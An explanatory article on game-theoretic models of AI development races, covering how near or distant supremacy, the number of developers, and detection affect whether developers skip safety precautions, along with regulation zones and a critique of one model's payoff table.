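# Near and distant AI supremacy: how the expected arrival date affects whether developers act safely

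## What AI supremacy is and why its distance could matter

AI supremacy is a decisive lead over rival companies or states that a developer wins in some domain through artificial intelligence. Developers who compete for such a lead can often move faster by skipping safety work, such as testing one system before building the next on top of it. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts modelled this competition mathematically in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, the length of the race greatly affects how developers behave and what a regulator should do about it.

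Suppose two equally skilled companies are building the same product, and each can work carefully or fast. If the finish is a year away and the first to arrive takes most of the market, a month spent on testing may decide the race. If the finish is thirty years away, both companies have to live on what they can sell along the way, they watch each other's conduct for decades, and an accident in the third year puts a great deal of later business at risk. Writing for a general audience in The Conversation, members of Han's team called the two cases "sprints" and "marathons" and argued that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate. Whether they are right depends on why the distance matters, and there is more than one possible reason.

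### Supremacy, transformative AI, timelines and races

The article in The Conversation describes supremacy as a clear technological advantage over rivals. According to the article, there are hundreds of separate AI races, some between firms and some between countries, with goals as different as marketing software and military hardware. A company that fields the first reliable self-driving car would have supremacy in one domain but no lead in drug design, and the harm from its shortcuts would fall mainly on its customers and other road users. General supremacy would be a lead across most domains at once, which people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work that humans do. The losers of that race would have few other markets to turn to, and no existing regulator oversees the whole field. A race for one product may also end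 in two years while the general race continues. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *To regulate or not*, a preprint of the 2020 paper, that their model treats even AGI as the goal of a single race, although reaching it would probably mean solving several problems on different schedules.

AI supremacy concerns a developer's position relative to its rivals, while transformative AI concerns the technology's effect on the world. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who was then choosing priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a term that did not require human-like generality, so a system that only sped up a few important sciences could qualify. A firm can win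 supremacy in online advertising without causing such a transition, and several developers could reach transformative AI together without any of them being supreme.

A timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a given level. Karnofsky, for instance, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more.

Competition between developers is a race in the sense that matters here when they can speed up by relaxing safety precautions and the payoff from winning is large enough to tempt them to do it. These two conditions come from *AI race*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference work for the effective altruism movement. Patent races and drug development can also meet them, and Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) say in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that their model applies to those as well.

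### Four ways in which time could matter

The final prize carries less weight the further away it is. When little work remains, the prize is much larger than anything a developer can earn along the way, but if it is spread over a great deal of remaining work, it may come to less than ordinary sales.

The distance to AI supremacy also determines how many chances a rival has to retaliate. If a developer cuts corners early in a long race, its rival may do the same for years, but at the end of a short race the rival has no time to respond.

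Safety research takes time. If learning to make a system safe takes ten years but the race ends in two years, developers must either wait or build the system without knowing how to make it safe. They would not face that choice in a race that lasts thirty years.

Enforcement also takes time to build, so a short race may end before anyone can police it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts note in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) that treaties on climate, fisheries and timber have been hard to monitor because the parties are sovereign, and that institutions able to punish are costly to set up and maintain.

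Race models represent the prize and the threat of retaliation, both of which affect developers' incentives. Research and enforcement affect what developers and governments are able to do. Models that fix the risk of an accident and the quality of monitoring in advance, such as Han's, leave out research and enforcement, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere.

The race models measure time in rounds of development rather than years. They treat a race as near when the prize, divided by the number of rounds, far exceeds the income from a single round. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round. With those numbers, the prize per round equals the income per round when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. If a round takes a month, thirty years contain only 360 rounds, so both of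 the races imagined above would count as near. The figures are arbitrary and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that a race lasting decades can still count as near if the prize is large enough.

Developers also act on the date they expect, which may be wrong. *To Regulate or Not* invokes the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences. Companies that believe they are in a race will behave as if they were. In their first version, Han and colleagues concluded that advertising AGI as imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions. They inferred this from their model, but the model takes the length of the race as given and does not include beliefs.

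### The game theory

Game theorists describe a choice like that of the two companies with a payoff table, which lists what a player earns for each combination of moves. Suppose the prize is worth 100. Two careful developers finish together and split it, and so do two fast ones, while a fast developer beats a careful one and takes everything. Fast work carries a 40 per cent chance of a setback that wipes out whatever the developer has won. The average earnings of the developer choosing the row are then:

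| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 60 | 30 |

If the rival is careful, a company earns 60 by working fast and 50 by working carefully. If the rival is fast, it earns 30 by working fast and 0 by working carefully. Both companies therefore do better by working fast whatever the other does, and each earns 30 when both could have earned 50 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, which from highest to lowest come from exploiting a cooperative partner, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited. The outcome in which both work fast is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only its own move.

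The dilemma depends on the numbers. If the chance of a setback rises to 60 per cent, the bottom row becomes 40 and 20. Careful work is now the best reply to a careful rival (50 against 40), while fast work is still the best reply to a fast one (20 against 0). There are now two equilibria, one in which both companies work carefully and one in which both work fast. The first is much better for both companies, but the table alone does not determine which one they will reach.

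Evolutionary game theory offers a way to settle it. Each member of a population follows some strategy, without needing to calculate anything, and strategies that earn more become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) stresses that this evolution can be cultural, a change in habits and norms, and that the theory's modest assumptions about rationality often suit social life better than those of classical game theory. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperators always earn less than the average, so their share of the population keeps shrinking.

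In the models of Han and colleagues, a developer compares its earnings with another's and copies that developer's strategy with a probability that rises with the gap between them. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. In a large population, this process favours the risk-dominant strategy, which is the one that earns more against an even mix of the two strategies. With a 60 per cent chance of a setback, careful work averages 25 against this mix and fast work averages 30. Imitation therefore favours fast work, even though a population of careful developers would be stable and would earn two and a half times as much as a population of fast ones. In this example, imitation favours careful work only when the chance of a setback exceeds two thirds. The strategy that imitation selects can thus earn much less than the one that is best for everyone, and a rule might be useful in such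 cases.

If the game is repeated for long enough, self-interest is a sufficient reason for care. Suppose two companies face the first table every round, and one of them starts careful and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. A rival that turns fast and stays fast gains 10 at once and loses 20 in every later round. This reasoning fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for going fast in that round, so both will. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they go fast there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people mostly ignore this logic, and in long games of known length they behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the final few rounds. Han and colleagues assume that the end is uncertain and that after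 each round there is a fixed probability that another will be needed. A probability of 99 per cent gives a race of 100 rounds on average.

In an AI race, unlike the textbook repeated game, the largest payoff comes once, at the end, and no round follows in which a loser could retaliate. The threat of retaliation therefore protects only the income that developers earn during the race. That income's share of the total payoff depends on how long the race lasts and how large the prize is, which is the main theoretical reason to expect developers to behave differently when supremacy is near than when it is distant.

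### From a race without length to a race with one

The first formal model of the problem did not include this effect. It appeared in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams each make a single choice, a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

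Capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium follows from one comparison. A team that trims its safety by a small amount improves its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against this, the team accepts extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The two effects balance when

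safety level = μ / (enmity × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team settles at a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, the danger disappears entirely.

In this example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when each of the two fully hostile teams knows its own capability, and it is also two thirds when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues considered this their surprising result, and it runs against the common hope that openness will make a race less dangerous. They added that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement would depend on.

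Armstrong and colleagues discuss the length of the race only in their conclusion, where they remark that a race of some duration would have a "ratchet effect", with each team cutting its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. If so, a longer race gives teams more time to become less careful. But a longer race could also keep teams careful, because it gives them more chances to retaliate against a rival that cuts its precautions. Their model can't be used to tell which view is right, because each team moves only once.

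In January 2019 Han and colleagues said they meant to fill this gap. Their research agenda proposed a race of many rounds in which teams choose safe or unsafe work, see what others have done and adapt. The model followed in July. In its basic version, a setback hits the developer that took the risk, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster strikes everyone. It also introduced the number of rounds as the measure of how near or distant supremacy is. Han and colleagues concluded that safe behaviour is much harder to achieve when supremacy is near. When it is distant, they argued, developers who reciprocate each other's behaviour keep one another safe with little outside help. By January 2020 the team had revised the second conclusion. The *To regulate or not* preprint still finds that careful strategies prevail in distant races, but adds that under some conditions they prevail too often, and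 that a regulator would then do better to encourage risk-taking.

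## A race model in which supremacy is near

Han and colleagues model a race between two developers working towards the same goal. In each round, each developer makes either a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move follows the precautions, costs the developer an amount c and takes it one step forward. An unsafe move skips the precautions, costs nothing and takes the developer s steps forward, where s, the speed advantage, is greater than 1. A developer that always moves safely needs an average of W rounds to finish, where W is the race length. One that always moves unsafely needs only W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100.

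Developers earn money both during the race and at the end. In each round the market pays an income b for the products that exist so far, and the two developers share it in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize B, and developers who finish together split it.

A developer that skips precautions in every round also suffers a setback with probability p_r, which destroys everything it has earned, including the prize. This risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer skips precautions, so doing so in half of them halves the risk. In each round, unsafe work is discovered with probability p_fo. Customers then refuse the product, and a safe rival takes the whole market. The developer earns nothing in that round but keeps its place in the race.

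| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| W | race length, in rounds for a safe developer | 100 |
| B | prize | 10,000 |
| b | round income | 4 |
| c | cost of one safe round | 1 |
| s | speed advantage of unsafe work | 1.5 |
| p_r | setback probability | 0.6 |
| p_fo | detection probability | 0 |

Most of the team's figures on near races use these values, apart from the detection probability. The prize comes to 100 per round, which is 25 times the round income, so the race counts as near.

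In a single round, leaving the prize and the setback aside, the developer choosing the row earns:

| | Rival moves safely | Rival moves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

The lower right cell describes two unsafe developers. Each earns half the market if neither is detected, the whole market if only its rival is detected, and nothing if it is detected itself. Without any detection, the top row of the table becomes 1 and 0.6, and the bottom row becomes 2.4 and 2. Each developer then earns more within a round by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, and the setback is its only reason to be careful. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones.

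### Three strategies and a prisoner's dilemma

A strategy is a rule that sets a developer's move in each round of the race. Always Safe and Always Unsafe use the same move in every round. Conditionally Safe starts with a safe move and then copies the rival's previous move. Han and colleagues compare strategies by their average payoff per round over the race.

Two Always Safe developers finish together and split the prize of 10,000. Each developer's half, spread over 100 rounds, is 50 per round. Each also earns 1 per round from the market after paying for its precautions, which brings its total to 51 per round.

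An Always Unsafe developer that meets an Always Safe one takes the entire prize. It finishes in 67 rounds, so the prize averages 150 per round, and the market adds 2.4. The developer has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a setback and keeping these gains, so its expected payoff is about 61 per round. The safe developer gets 0.6 per round.

Two Always Unsafe developers split the prize, so each gets 75 per round from it, plus 2 from the market. The chance of a setback lowers each developer's expected payoff to about 31 per round.

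| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, so both earn 31 instead of the 51 they would earn if both acted safely. Market income hardly matters, contributing less than 1 of the 61 that an unsafe developer expects to earn against a safe one.

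Copying the rival's last move achieves almost nothing here, though it can sustain safe behaviour in an ordinary repeated game. When a Conditionally Safe developer meets an Always Unsafe one, it falls half a step behind in the first round. Both then advance at the same speed, so the unsafe developer stays ahead and wins the prize. Retaliating raises the Conditionally Safe developer's earnings from 0.6 to about 2 per round and lowers its rival's only from 60.96 to 60.80. The team's payoff formula leaves out the setback risk that the Conditionally Safe developer runs while retaliating, but its earnings are so small that this hardly matters. In their later paper on incentives, Han and colleagues leave the conditional strategy out of the main analysis of near races, noting that it does not improve safety. They also leave out a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move,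 which Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added to the model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### Imitation in a population of 100

Han and colleagues let these strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 developers, any of whom may race against any other. When a developer A compares its average earnings, f_A, with the earnings f_B of a developer B, it adopts B's strategy with probability

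1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

Under this rule, called the Fermi rule, the number β sets how strongly earnings guide imitation. If β is 0, A copies B half the time regardless of what either earns. If β is very large, A copies B whenever B earns more and never otherwise. At β = 0.1, the value in most of the team's figures, A has a 73 per cent chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more and a 95 per cent chance of copying one that earns 30 more. Occasional random trials allow a strategy that has died out to return.

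Suppose 99 developers are Always Safe and one switches to Always Unsafe. It earns 61 while the others average a little over 50, and they start to copy it. With the payoffs above, the chance that its strategy spreads to the whole population is about 65 per cent. If the two strategies earned the same, that chance would be 1 per cent. A single Always Safe developer among 99 unsafe ones earns 0.6 while the others earn about 31, and the chance that its strategy spreads to all of them is practically zero. The population therefore soon becomes unsafe and stays that way.

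The team's computed long-run frequencies agree. With a setback probability of 0.6, Always Unsafe takes over nearly the whole population. With a setback probability of 0.9, it disappears, and Always Safe and Conditionally Safe developers share the population. Either of these can displace the other only by chance, because they behave identically when nobody is unsafe.

The result at 0.9 describes an average over a very long time. An Always Unsafe developer now earns only 15 against a safe rival and 8 against an unsafe one, far less than the 51 that safe developers earn against each other. But a lone safe developer among unsafe ones still earns less than they do, and its strategy spreads to everyone less than once in 500 attempts. Safety prevails in the long run because a change from safe to unsafe is even rarer. An industry that began unsafe might therefore go through many races before it became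 safe. If supremacy is near and can be won only once, developers may not have that many races to learn from.

### Two thresholds

The results at 0.6 and 0.9 differ because a threshold lies between these values. A second threshold lies below 0.6. Both are easy to derive when the prize is so large that the round income and the cost of precautions are negligible.

The collective threshold is the setback probability above which developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe. Two safe developers earn B/(2W) each per round. Two unsafe developers earn s times as much, because they finish s times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is better for both when

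B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The selection threshold is the setback probability above which imitation favours a safe strategy over Always Unsafe. In a large population, imitation favours whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of the two. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, or three halves of a prize in two races. A safe developer wins half a prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. Imitation favours safety when

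B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Including the round income and the cost of precautions changes them to 0.338 and 0.775, so the approximation is good.

The formulas no longer include the race length or the prize. Shortening the example from 100 rounds to 10 moves each threshold by less than half a percentage point, so within the near regime, how near supremacy is makes almost no difference. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator does not need to know when supremacy will arrive, only whether the race is near or distant.

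The lower threshold depends on measuring earnings per round. At low risk, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones only because they collect the same prize in two thirds of the time. Measuring per round is reasonable if a developer can begin another race as soon as one ends. If the race happens once and only total earnings matter, finishing early is worth almost nothing to the pair, and in the example mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the setback probability exceeds about 1 per cent. The choice of measure matters a good deal for general supremacy, which a developer would presumably win only once.

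Between the thresholds, developers as a group would do better to be safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. This dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma only up to a setback probability of 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 in the example. Above that point, a developer facing a safe rival does best to be safe as well. At 0.75, its payoff is 51 if it stays safe and 38 if it skips precautions. Safety would then persist once about 60 per cent of developers had adopted it. A regulator might need to enforce safety only until the industry reached that share, whereas below 0.67 each developer would be tempted to skip precautions again as soon as the rule lapsed.

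### Three zones and the case for regulation

Han and colleagues give names to the regions on either side of the dilemma zone as well. Below the collective threshold is the innovation zone, where developers are unsafe and earn more by it. Above the selection threshold is the compliance zone, where they are safe and earn more by that. One setback probability from each zone shows the difference, with the other values as before:

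| Setback probability | Each earns if all are safe | Each earns if all are unsafe | Imitation favours | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 69 | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 0.6 | 51 | 31 | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 8 | Safe | Compliance |

A rule that made everyone work safely would raise average earnings by 20 per round in the dilemma zone and lower them by 18 in the innovation zone. It would change nothing in the compliance zone, where developers end up working safely without it. The team therefore wants near races regulated only in the dilemma zone. They accept that a regulator might help in the other two zones by encouraging the better behaviour while developers are still experimenting and slow to copy what works.

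Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) wrote in The Conversation that the races due to end soonest need regulation most. In the model, this is therefore true only where the risk is neither low nor very high.

"Social welfare" in these calculations is the average income of the developers, and excludes customers and bystanders. The team also examined what happens if one developer's setback destroys some or all of its safe rival's earnings. Neither threshold changes in a near race, because a safe developer beaten by an unsafe one has only 0.6 per round left to lose. But if unsafe work injures people outside the race, counting that harm against unsafe development lowers the collective threshold. The innovation zone could then shrink or vanish, so its size in the model is a poor guide to how much risk a government should tolerate.

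The speed advantage also determines which zone a race is in. At a setback probability of 0.8, a race in which unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work is in the compliance zone, just above the selection threshold. If unsafe work is twice as fast, the collective threshold rises to 0.5 and the selection threshold to 0.83, which puts the race in the dilemma zone. If it is six times as fast, the collective threshold rises to 0.83 and the race is in the innovation zone. A new technique that made shortcuts more productive could therefore change the recommended policy even if the setback probability stayed the same.

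A regulator following this advice would need to know both the setback probability and the speed advantage. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, doubt that it could know them in time. They cite the technology scholar David Collingridge's 1980 argument that nobody can predict a technology's effects until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to control. They propose binding pledges between developers to get around this. In the example, imposing safety at a setback probability of 0.1 and failing to impose it at 0.6 are mistakes of about the same size, 18 and 20 per round. If harm to outsiders is counted, the second mistake is worse, which favours regulation when the regulator cannot tell the zones apart.

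### More than two developers

Extra rivals make safe behaviour harder to sustain. In a race among N equally skilled developers, the collective threshold remains at 1 − 1/s, but Han and colleagues show that the selection threshold rises to

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

With two developers, N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. For a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are:

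| Developers | Collective threshold | Selection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The formula comes from comparing the two strategies across every possible number of safe rivals, with equal weight on each. In a race of five, a safe developer gets a share of the prize only if all four rivals are safe too, and its share is then one fifth. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if all four rivals are safe, half if one is unsafe, a third if two are, and so on down to a fifth if all four are. These shares add up to 2.28 prizes, and the speed advantage raises their value to 3.43. That is 17 times the safe developer's one fifth, so imitation favours safety only if an unsafe developer loses everything in at least 16 races out of 17.

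Merging five developers into two would move a race with a setback probability of 0.85 out of the dilemma zone, but a race with a setback probability of 0.6 would stay in it.

The effect is so strong partly because a single unsafe developer is certain to beat any number of safe ones. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, capability matters too, and extra teams can lower the danger. They raise it when no team knows anyone's capability and when all capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on how much capability matters. For teams that are half as hostile as they could be, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent if capability ranges from 0 to 1. If it ranges from 0 to 5, the same change lowers the chance from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. With the wider range, only weak teams take risks, and the winner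 is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Economists have since reached a similar conclusion using a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Mergers can therefore improve welfare in some settings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and concentrates on estimating the size of the incentives behind it.

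These models differ in who a disaster harms and in whether developers choose between two options or adjust their precautions by degrees, so their agreement is good evidence that having more competitors usually makes developers more tempted to skip safety work. The exact thresholds, such as 0.94 for five developers, apply only to Han's model.

### Why detection makes little difference

Watching developers more closely barely helps in a near race, at least if a developer caught acting unsafely loses only that round's income.

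Suppose the detection probability is 1, so that an unsafe developer never sells anything during the race. Against a safe rival, its expected earnings fall only from 61 to 60 per round, because it still finishes first and takes the prize. The safe rival now has the market to itself and earns 3 instead of 0.6. Two unsafe developers racing each other expect 30 each, down from 31. The order of the payoffs is unchanged, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Perfect detection lowers the selection threshold only from 0.775 to 0.760.

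Over a race of 67 rounds, the unsafe developer gives up at most 160 in market income while competing for a prize of 10,000. Han and colleagues also tested keeping it out of the market for many rounds after each detection. They found the same results in near races, since these longer penalties do not affect who wins the prize. In two later papers on near races, they leave detection out of the payoff table.

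To change behaviour in a near race, a penalty would have to slow the unsafe developer down or put the prize at risk. The team's later work on punishment uses penalties that slow the developer down. Over a million rounds, by contrast, the same prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to each round's earnings, so a developer that loses its market loses nearly everything it was working for.

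## The same race when supremacy is distant

If the race lasts a million rounds and the other values are the same as in the near race, a safe developer earns a million from sales after paying for its precautions. Half the prize adds only 5,000, so the developer has little reason to hurry.

Retaliation becomes effective for the same reason. A Conditionally Safe developer that copies an unsafe rival still loses the prize, but it wins back half the market and earns 2 per round, while an Always Safe developer would earn only 0.6. The rival earns 2.4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, instead of 2.4 in every round.

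Detection also matters more when supremacy is distant. If customers discover half of all unsafe work, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 1.2 per round from sales instead of 2.4, and there is no large prize to make up for the loss. Han and colleagues found that, in a distant race, shutting a developer out of the market for a large part of the remaining rounds has the same effect as detecting unsafe work in every round.

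### Thresholds in a very long race

The thresholds are easy to derive if the prize is negligible and nobody detects unsafe work. Two safe developers each earn b/2 − c per round. Two unsafe developers each earn b/2 and keep it with probability 1 − p_r. Developers are better off if all are safe when

b/2 − c > (1 − p_r) × b/2, which means p_r > 2c/b.

This is the collective threshold. For the selection threshold, compare what Conditionally Safe and Always Unsafe earn against an even mix of the two. In Han and colleagues' payoff table, a Conditionally Safe developer earns b/2 − c from a rival of its own kind and b/2 from an unsafe one. An Always Unsafe developer expects (1 − p_r) × b/2 from either. Imitation favours Conditionally Safe when

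b − c > (1 − p_r) × b, which means p_r > c/b.

With a round income of 4 and a cost of 1, the collective threshold is 0.50 and the selection threshold is 0.25.

The speed advantage appears in neither formula because two equally fast developers split the market evenly, whatever their speed, and a Conditionally Safe developer matches its unsafe rival's speed from the second round on. An Always Safe developer, however, loses part of the market to a faster rival in every round, so its selection threshold rises from 0.64 when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work to 0.80 when it is three times as fast.

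Detection lowers the collective threshold to 1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²)), and the selection threshold for Conditionally Safe is always half of that.

Han and colleagues computed the long-run behaviour of 100 developers in races of a million rounds, with a setback probability of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1. Conditionally Safe makes up 70 per cent of the population over time, Always Safe 17 per cent and Always Unsafe 13 per cent. In a near race, a setback probability of 0.4 falls in the dilemma zone, and nearly everyone ends up unsafe. The payoffs per round, leaving out the prize (which adds less than 0.01), explain the difference:

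| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe | Rival is Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

A single Conditionally Safe developer among Always Unsafe ones earns 1.98 while the others each earn 1.19, so they soon copy it. Always Unsafe returns mainly when the whole population has become Always Safe by chance, because Always Safe developers don't retaliate.

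Developers in this population mostly act safely and earn about 1.00 each. They would each earn 1.19 if all of them acted unsafely. Competition has again selected the behaviour that leaves them worse off, which in this case is acting safely.

### From a hundred rounds to a million

The table below shows how the thresholds change as the race gets longer. Its values are recomputed from Han and colleagues' payoff formulas, assuming no detection and keeping the other values the same as in the near race.

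| | W = 100 | W = 10,000 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize per round | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Collective threshold | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Selection threshold, Conditionally Safe | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

At 100 rounds, the selection threshold is far above the collective one, and the gap between them is the near race's dilemma zone. At 10,000 rounds, the two thresholds are almost equal. At a million rounds, the selection threshold is below the collective one, so between 0.25 and 0.50 developers act safely even though they would earn more by acting unsafely.

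They reverse order at about 9,100 rounds, or about 760 years if a round takes a month. That figure depends on the prize, which is arbitrarily set at 10,000. More generally, the order reverses once the prize is worth less than about a quarter of everything the market pays out during the race.

Apart from a first-round term that soon becomes negligible, the race length enters the formulas only through B/W, the prize per round. A race of 10,000 rounds for a prize of 1,000,000 therefore has the same thresholds, 0.34 and 0.77, as a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. If developers come to believe that supremacy is worth ten times as much as they had thought, they have as much reason to cut corners as if it were ten times closer. In the race model, sharing the prize would make a near race behave more like a distant one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review,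 mentions one proposal of this kind, the Windfall Clause, under which developers would share extraordinary AI profits more broadly.

### The advice to encourage risk-taking

Han and colleagues conclude that in the dilemma zone of a distant race, a regulator should promote "speedy innovation" rather than safety, and that less monitoring would raise developers' earnings there. They find that an intermediate level of monitoring is best where the setback probability is high.

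In an article for The Conversation, which The Next Web reprinted in 2022 as *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated*, the team similarly told the public that regulating long races kept them from reaching their potential. Han's later summary, *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), is harder to interpret. Han describes winners of long races as taking risks only when the risk is low, then writes that such risk-taking "should be regulated for society's benefit". Read literally, this is the opposite of the earlier advice, though Han may have meant that regulators should promote such risk-taking.

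### A risk missing from the payoff table

The advice depends heavily on one number in the payoff table. When a Conditionally Safe developer meets an Always Unsafe one, both work unsafely in every round after the first, yet the Conditionally Safe developer earns 1.98 per round and the Always Unsafe developer earns 1.19. Almost all of this difference arises because the formula applies the setback risk only to the Always Unsafe developer.

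The paper's text gives no reason to treat them differently, since it ties the risk to the share of rounds in which a developer ignores precautions, and that share is almost the same for both. The appendix derives the selection threshold of c/b from the same payoff, and the published shares of 70, 17 and 13 per cent also follow only if retaliation carries no risk, so the omission is more than a misprint in the table.

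The omission changes the result in a distant race, though it hardly mattered in the near one. If retaliation carries the risk that the text describes, the selection thresholds for Conditionally Safe at the three race lengths become 0.78, 0.65 and 0.50. The last equals the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone shrinks to nothing as the race gets longer and never reverses. In the simulated case, with a setback probability of 0.4 and a detection probability of 0.1, the long-run share of Always Unsafe rises from 13 to about 73 per cent. Unsafe work also gives the group its highest payoff at that level of risk, so a regulator would not need to encourage a change in behaviour.

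Without detection, the same holds at every race length. If the single safe round at the start is ignored, the two thresholds are:

- collective: 1 − (B/2W + b/2 − c) / (sB/2W + b/2)
- selection: 1 − (B/2W + b/2 − c) / (3sB/2W + b/2)

The two formulas differ only in the prize term, which is three times as large in the second denominator. The selection threshold is therefore higher whenever there is a prize, so imitation never favours Conditionally Safe where unsafe work would give the group a higher payoff. Always Safe has an even higher selection threshold.

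The original number might be defensible if only a developer that wins or ties the race can suffer a setback, as in the experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han later based on this model. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) likewise tied the chance of a disaster to how often the winning team had skipped precautions. Under such a rule, a Conditionally Safe developer would run no risk against an Always Unsafe one, because it always loses. The rule suits a danger that comes from the finished system, such as an AGI that its maker can't control, but it fits a distant race badly, because the danger to a developer's earnings then comes mostly from the products it sells along the way. A company that sold unsafe products for a million rounds would be immune to accidents because its rival was half a step ahead. The 2020 paper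 also refers to setbacks "during the race", which fits the stricter reading better.

### Where a reversal remains

Some reversal survives the correction if customers detect a moderate share of unsafe work. Suppose they detect half of it and the setback probability is 0.1. Leaving out the prize, the payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
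| **Always Unsafe** | 1.08 | 1.35 |

Two unsafe developers earn 1.35 each, and two safe ones earn 1.00 each. But a safe developer does very well against an unsafe one, since it takes the whole market whenever customers catch its rival acting unsafely. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, safe ones average 1.40 and unsafe ones about 1.22, so imitation favours safety. The two strategies earn the same average, 1.12, when about 85 per cent of developers are safe.

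This reversal does not depend on the Conditionally Safe strategy, so correcting that strategy's payoff does not affect it. At a detection probability of 0.5, it occurs at all setback probabilities below 0.33. With the example's income, cost and speed, it occurs only if the detection probability is between about 0.18 and 0.71. Below that range, wherever unsafe work would earn developers more, imitation favours neither safe strategy. Above it, developers earn more if all are safe, whatever the setback probability.

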